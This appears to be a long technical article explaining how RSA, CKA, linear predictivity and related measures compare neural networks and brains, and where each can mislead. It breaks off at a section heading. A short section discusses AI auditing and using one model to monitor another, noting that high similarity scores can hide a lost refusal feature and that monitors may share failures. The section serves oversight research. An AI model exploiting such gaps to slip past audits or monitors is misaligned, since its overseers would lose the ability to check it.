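# What neuroscience model-comparison methods can and cannot show about AI internals

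## Comparing two networks by their internal activity

Brains and artificial neural networks both turn inputs into outputs by way of a great deal of internal activity, and neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have devised numerical measures for comparing that activity between two systems. Three kinds are in wide use. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) both compare how two systems arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Linear predictivity, the usual basis of benchmarks that rank models by their resemblance to the brain, is how well a fitted linear formula predicts one system's activity from the other's. (The "alignment" in CKA's name is the agreement of two tables of numbers and has no connection with aligning an AI system with human values.)

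Neuroscientists use these measures to compare brains with other brains and with computer models, and machine-learning researchers now use them to compare AI models with each other. Whether a high score is evidence that two AI models work the same way, or even pursue the same goals, depends on what goes into the score.

### Units, layers and the activation matrix

An artificial neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results, usually applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the sum, and passes on the resulting number. That number is the unit's activation for the network's current input. The units are arranged in an input layer, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. In ordinary training, nobody specifies what a particular hidden unit should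 respond to.

To compare two networks, a researcher runs the same set of inputs, such as a thousand photographs, through both and records the activations of one layer in each. This set is called a probe set, or a stimulus set in neuroscience. The recordings from each network form a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines a layer's representation as this N × D matrix, for N inputs and D units. Brain recordings take the same form, except that each column is a single neuron or, in functional MRI, a voxel, which is a small block of tissue where blood oxygen serves as an indirect sign of neural activity.

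Each row is also a point in a space with one axis per unit, which philosophers and neuroscientists call the state space. "Representation" has a modest meaning here. Kieval (2022) points out in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* that neuroscientists typically use the word for information that later processes can read out to produce behavior, while philosophers have mostly asked what makes an internal state *about* something.

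### Why units do not pair up

The numbering of units within a hidden layer is arbitrary, so column 1 of one matrix need not correspond to column 1 of the other. If two units in the same layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network computes exactly what it did before, but two columns of its matrix trade places. A layer of 100 units has about 10^158 possible orderings, and there is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random weights to arrive at the same one.

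Searching for the best pairing of units helps only partly. If one layer has 512 units and the other 768, then 256 units have no partner, and the information carried by one unit in one network may be spread over a dozen in the other. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) reject neuron-to-neuron matching between brains because different individuals have different numbers of neurons. A brain and a model have no common coordinates at all, since a voxel pools the activity of many cells and a unit is a number in a program.

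One way out is to compare inputs with inputs, inside each system, before comparing the systems. Here are two invented networks and three photographs.

| Input | Network A, unit 1 | Network A, unit 2 | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 | Network B, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Dog | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Truck | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 |

The networks look unrelated when compared column by column, and they have different numbers of columns. In both networks, though, the straight-line distance between rows is 1 for the cat and dog, 5 for the cat and truck, and about 4.5 for the dog and truck. This pattern of distances is the representational geometry. N inputs yield N(N − 1)/2 distances however many units the layer has, so the two networks' distances can be compared pair by pair. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, in *Representational geometry*, call comparing distances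 this way the "representational dissimilarity trick". RSA uses it directly, CKA does something close to it with inner products (a standard way of multiplying two rows together), and linear predictivity instead fits a translation from one system's columns to the other's.

The distances don't show which units carried the activity or what those units respond to. Before RSA was named, researchers already disagreed about whether losing this information matters.

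### From a quarrel about meaning to a standard tool

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland, impressed by the neural networks of the day, argued that the brain represents the world in patterns of activation. On his view, each pattern is a position in a state space, and concepts are similar when their positions are close. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this gives no way to compare two people's concepts. They argued that two concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, which requires the same dimensions, and that deciding whether two dimensions are the same raises the old problem of deciding whether two meanings are the same.

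Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared networks by correlating the distances between their hidden-layer activation patterns instead of matching individual dimensions. They trained small networks to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They varied the number of hidden units and the numerical encoding of the samples, and likened the different encodings to the senses of different species. When networks of different widths were trained on the same encoding, their distances correlated at about 0.93 on average. The evidence across encodings was more mixed. Three encodings gave correlations above 0.8 with one another, but those three were already similar at the input. In a second experiment, two less similar encodings gave a correlation of only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was most likely due to shorter training.

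They presented the measure as a criterion of similar *content*, and Churchland welcomed it as "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it didn't address their question, because the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. They granted that a method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes would be good to have, but said it would show nothing about meaning without a further argument connecting the two spaces, which Churchland had not supplied. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are alive. Their concepts coincide on the three shared dimensions, but Fodor and Lepore saw no reason to conclude that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

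The supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* illustrates the dispute with a clearer example. One person places dogs at "small" on size and "medium" on speed, and another places them at "small" on usefulness and "medium" on furriness. Both people give dogs the same position, but they think of dogs in quite different ways.

Fodor and Lepore's second complaint is easier to overlook but perhaps more useful here. Things that are similar but not identical are similar only in some respects, and it can matter a great deal which ones. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it is very similar to the same landscape without one, but the tiger is an important difference.

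Churchland's defenders can fairly reply that people with different brains and experiences share beliefs, as Kieval notes, so any workable account of representation in state spaces needs a standard that does not require matching dimensions. Relative distance is a natural candidate. Researchers who only want to know whether two systems arrange inputs alike can also set meaning aside. The objection applies again once they make claims about what the two systems represent, and *Some pitfalls* argues that it then applies to RSA much as it did to Churchland.

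Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Neuroscientists had models, electrode recordings, brain scans and behavioral data, but no agreed way to match a model's units to a recording's channels, or one subject's channels to another's. Comparing tables of distances let them skip this matching. In the monkey and human study of the same year, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used electrode recordings from 674 cells in two monkeys and scans of four people, all made with the same 92 pictures, and compared only the resulting tables. Kieval finds that Laakso and Cottrell's work already contained all the tools RSA needs.

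In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) improved on earlier models with a network selected for its skill at recognizing objects. They used no neural data to select the network, but with a linear map fitted on top, its layers predicted the responses of neurons in two higher areas of the monkey visual system. Yamins and colleagues took this to suggest that a similar pressure to perform had shaped the brain's mechanisms. That inference goes from predicting activity to explaining how it came about, and much of the later argument over these methods is about inferences of this kind.

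In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare artificial networks, drawing on both Laakso and Cottrell and RSA. They wanted to know, among other things, whether networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn similar representations. The neuroscientist Alex Williams writes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that CKA has since become the default in machine learning, and he cites a review that counted well over 30 similarity measures in use. Williams thinks the field is still working out what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

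### Four claims of rising strength

Two models can be alike in several ways, each requiring different evidence. They may have similar representations, meaning that a layer of one arranges the inputs in a given probe set much as a layer of the other does. They may compute the same function, mapping the same inputs to the same outputs. They may use the same mechanism, getting from input to output by the same causal steps. Or they may pursue the same goal, steering toward the same outcome across varied circumstances. RSA, CKA and linear predictivity provide direct evidence only about representations, so using them to claim that two models share a function, mechanism or goal requires a further inference.

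Two networks can have similar representations and still compute different functions. Suppose two taxi drivers, Ruth and Pavel, both know their city and would give about the same distance between any two landmarks. Their representations of the city are similar, but Ruth takes the fastest route and Pavel takes the one without tolls, so they drive different routes for the same request.

Suppose Pavel stops trying to save on tolls, so he and Ruth now drive the same route between any two addresses. Ruth works out each route from the map in her head, while Pavel looks it up in a very long list he has memorized. They share a function but not a mechanism. If a bridge closed, Ruth could work out a detour, but Pavel's list would still give the route over the bridge.

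Now let Pavel forget the list and plan from the map exactly as Ruth does. He may still be trying to fit in as many fares as possible before midnight, while she wants her passengers to arrive in good shape. On an ordinary night the fastest route serves both purposes. With a carsick passenger in the back, Ruth slows down and Pavel does not. (A complete account of everything in the two drivers' heads would include this difference. In practice a claim of shared mechanism covers some part of a system, here the planning of routes, and leaves the rest open.)

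The stronger claims require someone to establish more, but one claim does not always imply another. Pavel could use his list to match every route Ruth takes without having a map. Klabunde and colleagues make the same point about networks, saying that similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations and that seemingly similar representations can lead to different outputs. The one inference they allow is that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

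Comparing two networks at one earlier layer leaves out their readouts, the parts that turn representations into outputs. Fodor and Lepore imagined a brain in which a certain pattern across some neurons triggers flight. If those neurons were placed in a larger brain, with the connections among them intact, the same pattern need not trigger flight. Its effect would depend on what the neurons connect to in the larger brain.

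### Audits and shared failures

Some practical questions about AI depend on the stronger claims. Suppose a company has audited a model for dangerous behavior and then trains it further to make a new version. A high similarity score between the two versions is a poor reason to rely on the old audit if the score supports only the claim about representations, because a changed readout can turn the same internal arrangement into different answers. Evidence that the versions have the same function would justify relying on the audit for the kinds of input on which someone had compared them. For untested inputs, the company would need reason to think that the mechanism is also the same. If the model acts on its own over many steps, in situations that no auditor foresaw, the company would also want to know whether the new version steers toward the same outcomes as the old one.

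The other question is whether models fail independently. Klabunde and colleagues list the design of ensembles, or groups of models that work together, among the uses of similarity measures. Having one model check another's work is much the same case. If each model misses one harmful request in a hundred and the misses are independent, both will miss about one in ten thousand. If they miss the same requests, the second model adds nothing. A low similarity score does not show that two models will fail in different places, because models that differ internally can still make the same mistake if they learned it from the same faulty data.

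## Representational similarity analysis and CKA: what the score measures

RSA starts from two systems' activation matrices for the same probe set. For each system, the researcher computes the distance between the activation patterns for every pair of inputs and records the distances in a square table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then lists the distances from each table in the same order, counting each pair once, and correlates the two lists. The 92 pictures in Kriegeskorte and colleagues' study of monkeys and people give 4,186 distances per list.

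The analyst chooses the probe set, then the layer or brain area, and then the distance measure. The probe set matters because two features that always occur together in it will look like one. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists three popular distances. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two patterns. Mahalanobis distance is the straight-line distance after a rescaling that evens out the noise. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across units, so it isn't affected by overall strength. If one photograph drives every unit exactly twice as hard as another, the correlation distance between them is zero.

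The analyst also has to choose how to correlate the lists. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired distances come to a straight line, while rank correlations such as Spearman's use only their order. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations for comparing models with brains, because a scanner may distort the distances between patterns of neural activity nonlinearly. Some crude models predict many tied distances, such as a model that predicts only that animals differ from objects. Most correlation coefficients can be higher for such a model than for the true one, so for these cases they recommend Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation that is less prone to the problem.

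*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a scheme in which researchers choose two functions, an inner one that compares inputs within each system and an outer one that compares the resulting tables. Two studies can therefore both report "RSA" but compute different quantities.

### Linear CKA

CKA fills the slots in a particular way. Let X and Y be the two activation matrices, with the same inputs as rows. Subtract each column's mean, so that every unit's activations average zero over the probe set. Linear CKA is then

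CKA(X, Y) = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ × ‖Y′Y‖)

The prime means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Each entry of Y′X pairs a unit in one network with a unit in the other, and equals the product of their activations on each input, summed over all inputs. The entry is far from zero when the two units rise and fall together, or when one rises as the other falls. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. So the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of Y′X, and the denominator uses the same kind of sum within each network to keep the score between 0 and 1.

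This numerator can be calculated without deciding which unit in one network matches which unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues start from an identity that gives the same numerator by multiplying the inner product of each pair of inputs in the first network by the inner product of the same pair in the second, then adding up the results. CKA also has nonlinear versions that can put more emphasis on small distances, but these gave similar results in most of their experiments.

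RSA and CKA are closely related, although their literatures are separate. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that RSA with squared Euclidean distances is identical to linear CKA if the analyst centers each distance table so that its rows and columns sum to zero, then compares the tables by cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the mean).

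Centering can change the score substantially. Suppose one network places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances between the inputs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Linear CKA is 0. The cosine similarity of the uncentered squared distances is 1/3, which according to Williams is the lowest possible score for three points in a plane. The Pearson correlation of the same squared distances is −1.

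### Three networks and four colored shapes

A slightly larger example shows what affects these scores. The probe set has four inputs, which vary in shape s (+1 for a circle, −1 for a square) and color c (+1 for red, −1 for blue). Network A has one unit for each feature. Network B has the same units, but its shape unit responds three times as strongly. Network C has only the strong shape unit.

| Input | Network A: (s, c) | Network B: (3s, c) | Network C: (3s) |
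|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3) |
| Blue circle | (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (3) |
| Red square | (−1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−3) |
| Blue square | (−1, −1) | (−3, −1) | (−3) |

A and B carry the same information, since dividing B's first unit by 3 gives A. C has lost the color information, so its activation is the same for a red circle as for a blue one.

The columns already average zero, so they need no centering. Multiplying the shape unit in A by the shape unit in B gives 1 × 3 on each of the four inputs, or 12 in total. The color units give 4, and the mixed pairings give 0, so the numerator is 12² + 4² = 160. The same products within A total 4 for shape and 4 for color, with norm √32 ≈ 5.66. Within B they total 36 and 4, with norm √1312 ≈ 36.22. The CKA score is 160 / (5.66 × 36.22) ≈ 0.78.

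For B and C, pairing the shape units gives 36, and pairing B's color unit with C's only unit gives 0. The numerator is therefore 36² = 1296. The norm within C is 36, so the score is 1296 / (36.22 × 36) ≈ 0.994. By this measure, B is far more similar to C, which cannot distinguish red from blue, than to the network that holds exactly the same information as B.

RSA gives the same verdict. The six pairs of inputs have these squared Euclidean distances:

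| The two inputs differ in | Pairs | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shape only | 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 40 | 36 |

B's distances average 26.67 and C's average 24. Subtracting these means leaves −22.67, 9.33 and 13.33 for B, and −24, 12 and 12 for C, with each set of three occurring twice. The products of the paired deviations add up to 1632, and the squares add up to about 1557 for B and 1728 for C, so the Pearson correlation is 1632 / √(1557 × 1728) ≈ 0.995. For A and B it is 0.59. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.87 for both pairs.

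High-variance features influence these scores by more than their share of the variance, because CKA squares the variances. Color accounts for 10% of the variance in B (4 parts in 40) but only about 1.2% of the sum under the square root in B's norm (16 parts in 1312). In the general form given by Kornblith and colleagues, CKA compares the principal components of the two networks, which are the directions along which each network's activations vary most. It weights the overlap between a component of one network and a component of the other by the product of their variances. The reversal, in which B scores closer to C than to A, occurs once B's shape signal is about 1.55 times as strong as its color signal, well below the factor of 3 in the example.

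Duplicating a feature can also increase its influence on the score. Nine unscaled copies of the shape unit would affect CKA exactly as tripling that unit's activations does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical treatment of when networks that solve the same task must resemble each other, makes the general point that scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in linear CKA. It adds that a redundant feature can give the representation a new direction.

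How much this matters in practice varies. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares brain scans with vision and language models. Switching from Pearson RSA to CKA raised the scores of one higher visual region and lowered those of early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components. But the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, so the overall map hardly changed. The problem is more serious for someone auditing a model than for someone mapping brain regions. If the feature that determines whether a model refuses a request accounts for little of the variance in its activations, a new version could lose that feature and still score 0.99 against the old one.

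### Procrustes distance and nearest neighbors

Procrustes distance compares the shapes of two point clouds more literally. The researcher rotates and reflects one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance. This is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, with X and Y centered as before. If one network is narrower, the researcher pads its matrix with columns of zeros.

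In the colored-shapes example, no rotation brings the networks closer together. The distance between A and B is √(4 × 2²) = 4, because their shape units differ by 2 on each of four inputs. The distance between B and C is 2, because they differ by 1 on each input, in the color column that C lacks. Scaling all the networks to the same overall size first changes these distances to 0.46 and 0.32. B is still closer to C than to A, but by a smaller margin than under CKA.

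*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) favors measures of this kind because they obey the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third cannot be very far from each other. Dissimilarities based on CKA and RSA can break this rule. In the example, with 1 − CKA as the distance, A is 0.22 from B and B is 0.006 from C, but A is 0.29 from C, which is more than the other two distances combined. This hardly matters for a single comparison, but it can mislead a researcher who is clustering hundreds of networks.

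Mutual nearest neighbors is a cruder measure that has become common in work on AI models. For each input, the researcher finds the k closest other inputs in each system, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by k, and averages over all inputs. The score ranges from 0, when the lists never overlap, to 1, when they always match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare vision models, which were given images, with language models, which were given the captions. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which re-examined that work, the comparison set k to 10 and used 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia.

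In both B and C, the nearest neighbor of each input is the one with the same shape and the other color. With k = 1 they therefore score a perfect 1, although C has no color in it. (In A, two neighbors are equally near to every input, so its score with B would depend on how the researcher breaks ties.)

### What a perfect score means

A measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by its invariances, the changes that leave its score the same. Linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances are invariant to rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, and adding the same activation pattern to the response to every input. They are also invariant to renumbering the units, which is a special case of rotation and reflection. Rescaling only one unit can change the score, which is why these measures can distinguish A from B. RSA with correlation distance, however, is sensitive to rotation,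 as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. Correlation distance subtracts each pattern's average over the units, and a rotation can change that average.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies the relations among inputs that each of several measures depends on. The table shows what a perfect score on each measure therefore means, with Procrustes distance added.

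| Perfect score | What the two systems share on the probe set |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance of 0 | All distances, exactly (up to one scale factor if the researcher equalized sizes first) |
| Linear CKA of 1 | All distances, up to one scale factor |
| RSA of 1, Pearson on squared distances | All squared distances, up to a scale factor and an added constant |
| RSA of 1, rank correlation | The order of all distances from smallest to largest |
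| Mutual nearest neighbors of 1 | The set of k nearest neighbors of every input |

Each row implies the ones below it, ties aside, but not the ones above. The added constant in the third row can make RSA and CKA disagree. If A gains four units, each with an activation of 2 for a different one of the four inputs and 0 for the rest, every squared distance rises by 8. The Pearson version of RSA still gives a score of 1 against the original A, while CKA drops to 0.94. For the rows further down, Shi and colleagues point out that stretching all the distances without changing their order preserves every neighbor set but can lower CKA.

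A linear CKA of exactly 1 is therefore quite a strong result, because it means that the two clouds of points have the same shape, so some combination of shifting, rotating, reflecting and uniform scaling maps one onto the other. This holds only for the inputs in the probe set. If someone tested B and C on red shapes only, B's color unit would never vary, centering would reduce its values to zero, and the two networks would score exactly 1.

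Scores just below 1 are much harder to interpret. In the example, B and C score 0.994 even though half the features have been lost. Murphy and colleagues found that raw scores can also rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated, as did Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

### The case for counting strong features more

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats A and B as the same. It finds the weighted sums of units in each network that correlate best with each other, and it is invariant to any linear change that the next layer could undo, including a change to the strength of a single unit. Earlier researchers preferred CCA for this invariance. They reasoned that if the next layer can divide by 3, the factor of 3 makes no difference to what the network does.

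In reply, Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many units as the probe set has inputs, a measure with this wider invariance gives every representation the same score, provided that no input's pattern is a weighted sum of the others'. Many real layers are that wide. They also argued that strength is meaningful in a trained network, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns high-variance directions first, and because networks that start from different random weights end up with similar strong components.

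"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" supports this claim with a test on ten image classifiers that had the same ten-layer design but were trained from different starting weights. The test measured how often the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while CCA and its variants managed between 1.4% and 15.1%. CKA's advantage did not extend to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. There, all the measures passed the test, and one version of CCA did slightly better than most.

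The test supports using CKA to recognize corresponding layers, which is what Kornblith and colleagues wanted it for. It also suggests that the strong components are the ones independently trained networks tend to share. Matching layers by depth cannot show whether the weak components matter to the output.

### Similarity as agreement between readouts

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) found a direct connection between geometry and what a network does with its activations, by way of linear readouts. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, and researchers often use one to test what information the layer holds. If a linear readout can recover color from a layer, color is easily available to the next layer.

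They start with a target, which is a number for each input, such as +1 for red and −1 for blue. For each network, they find the readout weights that best match the target, subject to a penalty on large weights. They then multiply the two readouts' outputs for each input and add up the products to measure how well the readouts agree on this target. Averaging this measure over random targets, and normalizing it so that a network compared with itself gets a perfect score, gives exactly linear CKA.

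In the colored-shapes example, when the target is shape, the best readout from B produces 9s. The factor of 3 enters twice, once through the unit's strength and once through its weight, which is larger because relying on a strong unit incurs less penalty. When the target is color, B's readout produces c. C's readout produces 9s for shape and nothing for color. The agreement between B and C is therefore 9 × 9 = 81 on shape and 0 on color. B's agreement with itself is 81 + 1 = 82, and C's is 81. Dividing 81 by √(82 × 81) gives 0.994 again. Color contributes to the average, but only as 1 part in 82.

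Changing the penalty in the same calculation produces other measures. If the penalty falls on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, strong and weak features count equally, and the average becomes a form of CCA. The same normalized score is then 1 for A and B and 0.71 for B and C, the reverse of CKA's ranking. So the choice between CKA and CCA depends partly on how heavily amplifying a weak signal should be penalized. Penalizing large weights is a reasonable assumption for a brain, where activity is noisy and connections take resources to maintain. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for an artificial network that can multiply a noise-free number by 3 without using extra resources.

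The averaging also involves an assumption about which tasks matter. Harvey and colleagues draw the targets so that the values for different inputs are uncorrelated. A task is then as likely to give two nearly identical photographs of a dog opposite labels as the same label, which is rarely true of real tasks. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could choose targets to suit each comparison. Someone who knew that color was the feature of interest here could make it the only target, and the agreement between B and C would then be zero.

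Procrustes distance is a stricter measure than average agreement between readouts. With suitable normalization, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two networks' readouts are close on average. The reverse holds only when the difference between the representations is concentrated in a few dimensions. If it is spread over many, the readouts can agree well on average even though the Procrustes distance is large. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study a relative of CKA that equals the average difference between readouts. They show that its square can be estimated without bias from a sample of inputs and neurons, which is impossible for CKA.

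### Usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) extends the idea beyond linear readouts of single targets. Usable information is information that a specified kind of predictor can extract. If only a complex nonlinear program could decipher a layer's color code, the layer contains color information that a linear readout cannot use. On this account, two representations are similar to the extent that each can be reconstructed from the other through an allowed family of maps. The score is taken from the direction with the worse reconstruction, so it is low when one representation has lost information that the other retains, even if reconstruction works well in the opposite direction.

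Which pair of networks counts as more similar depends on the family of maps allowed. If the maps are limited to rotations and reflections with uniform scaling, A and B can each account for 80% of the other's variance, and B and C for 90%. If any linear map is allowed, A and B rise to 100%, but B and C stay at 90% because no map can restore the color that C has lost. The pairs therefore rank as they do under CKA with the first family, and in the opposite order with the second.

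That match with CKA seems to hold fairly widely. Almudévar and Ortega trained or collected 58 image-recognition models and compared their layers. For the simplest type of network, they checked CKA and RSA against a score for reconstruction by rotation and scaling. The reconstruction score accounted for 93.7% of the variation in CKA and 91.2% in RSA. They treat this as evidence that CKA and RSA are good stand-ins for the information usable through rotation and scaling alone, though they say they have shown the link empirically and not proved it. All the models were trained on labeled images and none was a Transformer, so whether the correlation is as strong inside a language model is still open.

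They also prove that if two representations can reconstruct each other perfectly, then both support the same tasks. Here, a representation supports a task if some readout from the allowed family could perform it, even if the trained network's actual readout does something else.

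## Linear predictivity and brain benchmarks

To measure linear predictivity, a researcher might show a few thousand photographs to a monkey while recording a hundred neurons, and run the same photographs through a network. For each neuron, she looks for a weighted sum of one layer's activations that matches the neuron's responses. If the layer has more units than there are photographs, some weighted sum can match almost any list of responses, including random ones, so she adds a penalty on large weights. This method, ridge regression, chooses the weights b that minimize

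‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

Here X is the layer's activation matrix, y lists the neuron's responses, and λ sets how strongly the fit penalizes large weights. The researcher then uses the weights to predict the neuron's responses to photographs not used in the fitting, and correlates the predictions with the recordings. The layer's score is usually the median correlation across neurons. She repeats this for every layer and keeps the best one, which tends to inflate the score.

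Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal looks at the same picture, and scanners add more noise. If half the variance in a voxel's responses is noise, even a perfect model can explain only the other half, and its predictions can correlate with the recording at no more than about 0.71. Researchers estimate this limit, the noise ceiling, by presenting the same inputs repeatedly, and then divide a model's score by it. A model that explains 30% of that voxel's variance therefore explains 60% of the explainable variance.

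Dividing a model's score by a low ceiling can make a small effect look large. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or listening, and reported that GPT2-XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance (the ceiling) in one set of brain scans. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed the same scans with a stricter test and found that the model explained 3 to 4% of the raw variance.

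### What the fitted map can hide

The score depends on which system is used to predict the other. In the colored-shapes example, given enough pictures to fit the weights, A and B predict each other perfectly, because the map can undo the extra strength of B's shape unit. B also predicts C, which has no color unit, because the map can give B's color unit a weight of zero. But C predicts B's shape unit and not its color unit, so its average score is 0.5.

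Brain benchmarks usually predict brain activity from model features and not the reverse, so features that the brain lacks do little to lower a model's score. The regression can give those features weights near zero, and it can also amplify a signal that is barely present in the layer.

A high score is also possible when information is missing. Cloos, Cueva and colleagues (2024) gradually adjusted synthetic data to resemble neural recordings from five experiments on nonhuman primates, to see how similar the data could become without encoding the variables the animals needed for their tasks. Linear regression and CKA both gave high scores to data that lacked these variables, but a good score on Procrustes distance was harder to reach. As with color in network B, leaving out a variable that accounts for little of the activity lowers the score only slightly.

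### Brain-Score and the case for prediction

Brain-Score, a public benchmark that Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks models by scores of this kind. It began with the ventral stream, a series of visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, or IT) that primates use to recognize objects, and later added language areas. It also scores models' behavior, and these scores tend to agree with the neural scores. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), the correlation between the two was 0.65 for V4 and 0.87 for IT.

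The idea behind the ranking goes back to the 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues, which compared many candidate networks and found that those better at recognizing objects also predicted IT better. The middle layers of their best network predicted V4, which feeds into IT, and its last layer predicted IT well. The regression does not favor matching layers to brain areas in this order, so the pattern is better evidence of a real correspondence than one high score would be.

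*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao et al., 2025) extends the link between performance and brain similarity to hundreds of models. It compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The vision models processed the photographs, and the language models processed captions for them. Brain similarity correlated with performance at 0.53 for the vision models and 0.89 for the language models. It rose with depth in vision models and peaked in the middle layers of language models. Shen and colleagues also followed models through training and report that brain similarity rose before performance did, which they take as a hint that brain-like representations may be an intermediate step toward ability.

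However, they used CKA, and raw CKA can rise with a network's size even for unrelated representations. The language models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models generally perform better, so size may account for part of the 0.89. Several of the 36 models were also fine-tuned versions of others, so they are not 36 independent cases. For vision, *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites contrary evidence from Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), who found that recent gains in performance have not brought greater similarity to the brain.

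Prediction is also useful in its own right. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) points to experiments in which researchers used predictive models to design images that strongly drove particular neurons. Such control would be better evidence than prediction, since a model that only tracked correlations in natural photographs should fail on unusual images. However, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that predict well differ greatly in how well they can control neurons.

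### Tests with a known answer

No one knows the brain's true design, so a brain benchmark can't show whether the correct model would win. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with artificial networks of known design. They used six designs: three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image; CORnet-S, a recurrent network, in which activity loops back; a transformer; and a "mixer," which alternates between combining image patches and combining features. They used each design in turn as the target and compared how well all six predicted it. The candidate with the target's design had different starting weights from the target, except in the mixer's case. The tests had no noise and used 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects, of the sort Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT.

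The correct design had the highest median score at most layers, but a wrong design scored highest at several layers in three of the targets. For example, CORnet-S sometimes predicted a ResNet18 better than another ResNet18 did. ResNet18 has no recurrent connections, but a neuroscientist who trusted the score would have concluded that the target had them. CKA scored the correct design highest for every target tested, though sometimes by a narrow margin.

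Han and colleagues then tested whether a target's broad family could be identified, which is closer to what neuroscientists ask. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out any candidate with the same design as the target. Across three targets, regression could not reliably separate the families at ten layers, and CKA could not at fifteen.

Their results on real monkey recordings are consistent with this. Trained networks of very different designs had nearly the same scores, with a standard deviation below 0.03 in V2, V4 and IT. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. In V1, however, networks with known V1 properties built in scored clearly higher than the rest, so the scores can reflect biological detail when a model has it. Identification improved with more natural pictures and, for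 CKA, with recordings from every unit. Han and colleagues acknowledge that both methods identify models reasonably well under ideal conditions.

Other studies have also failed to distinguish between models. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues tested nine network designs on the representational geometry of 62 object images and found that all nine did well once they were trained and fitted. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of several pictures was the odd one out. It then generated artificial judgments from each fitted model in turn and found that the model that fitted them best was not always the one that had generated them.

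### What regression rewards

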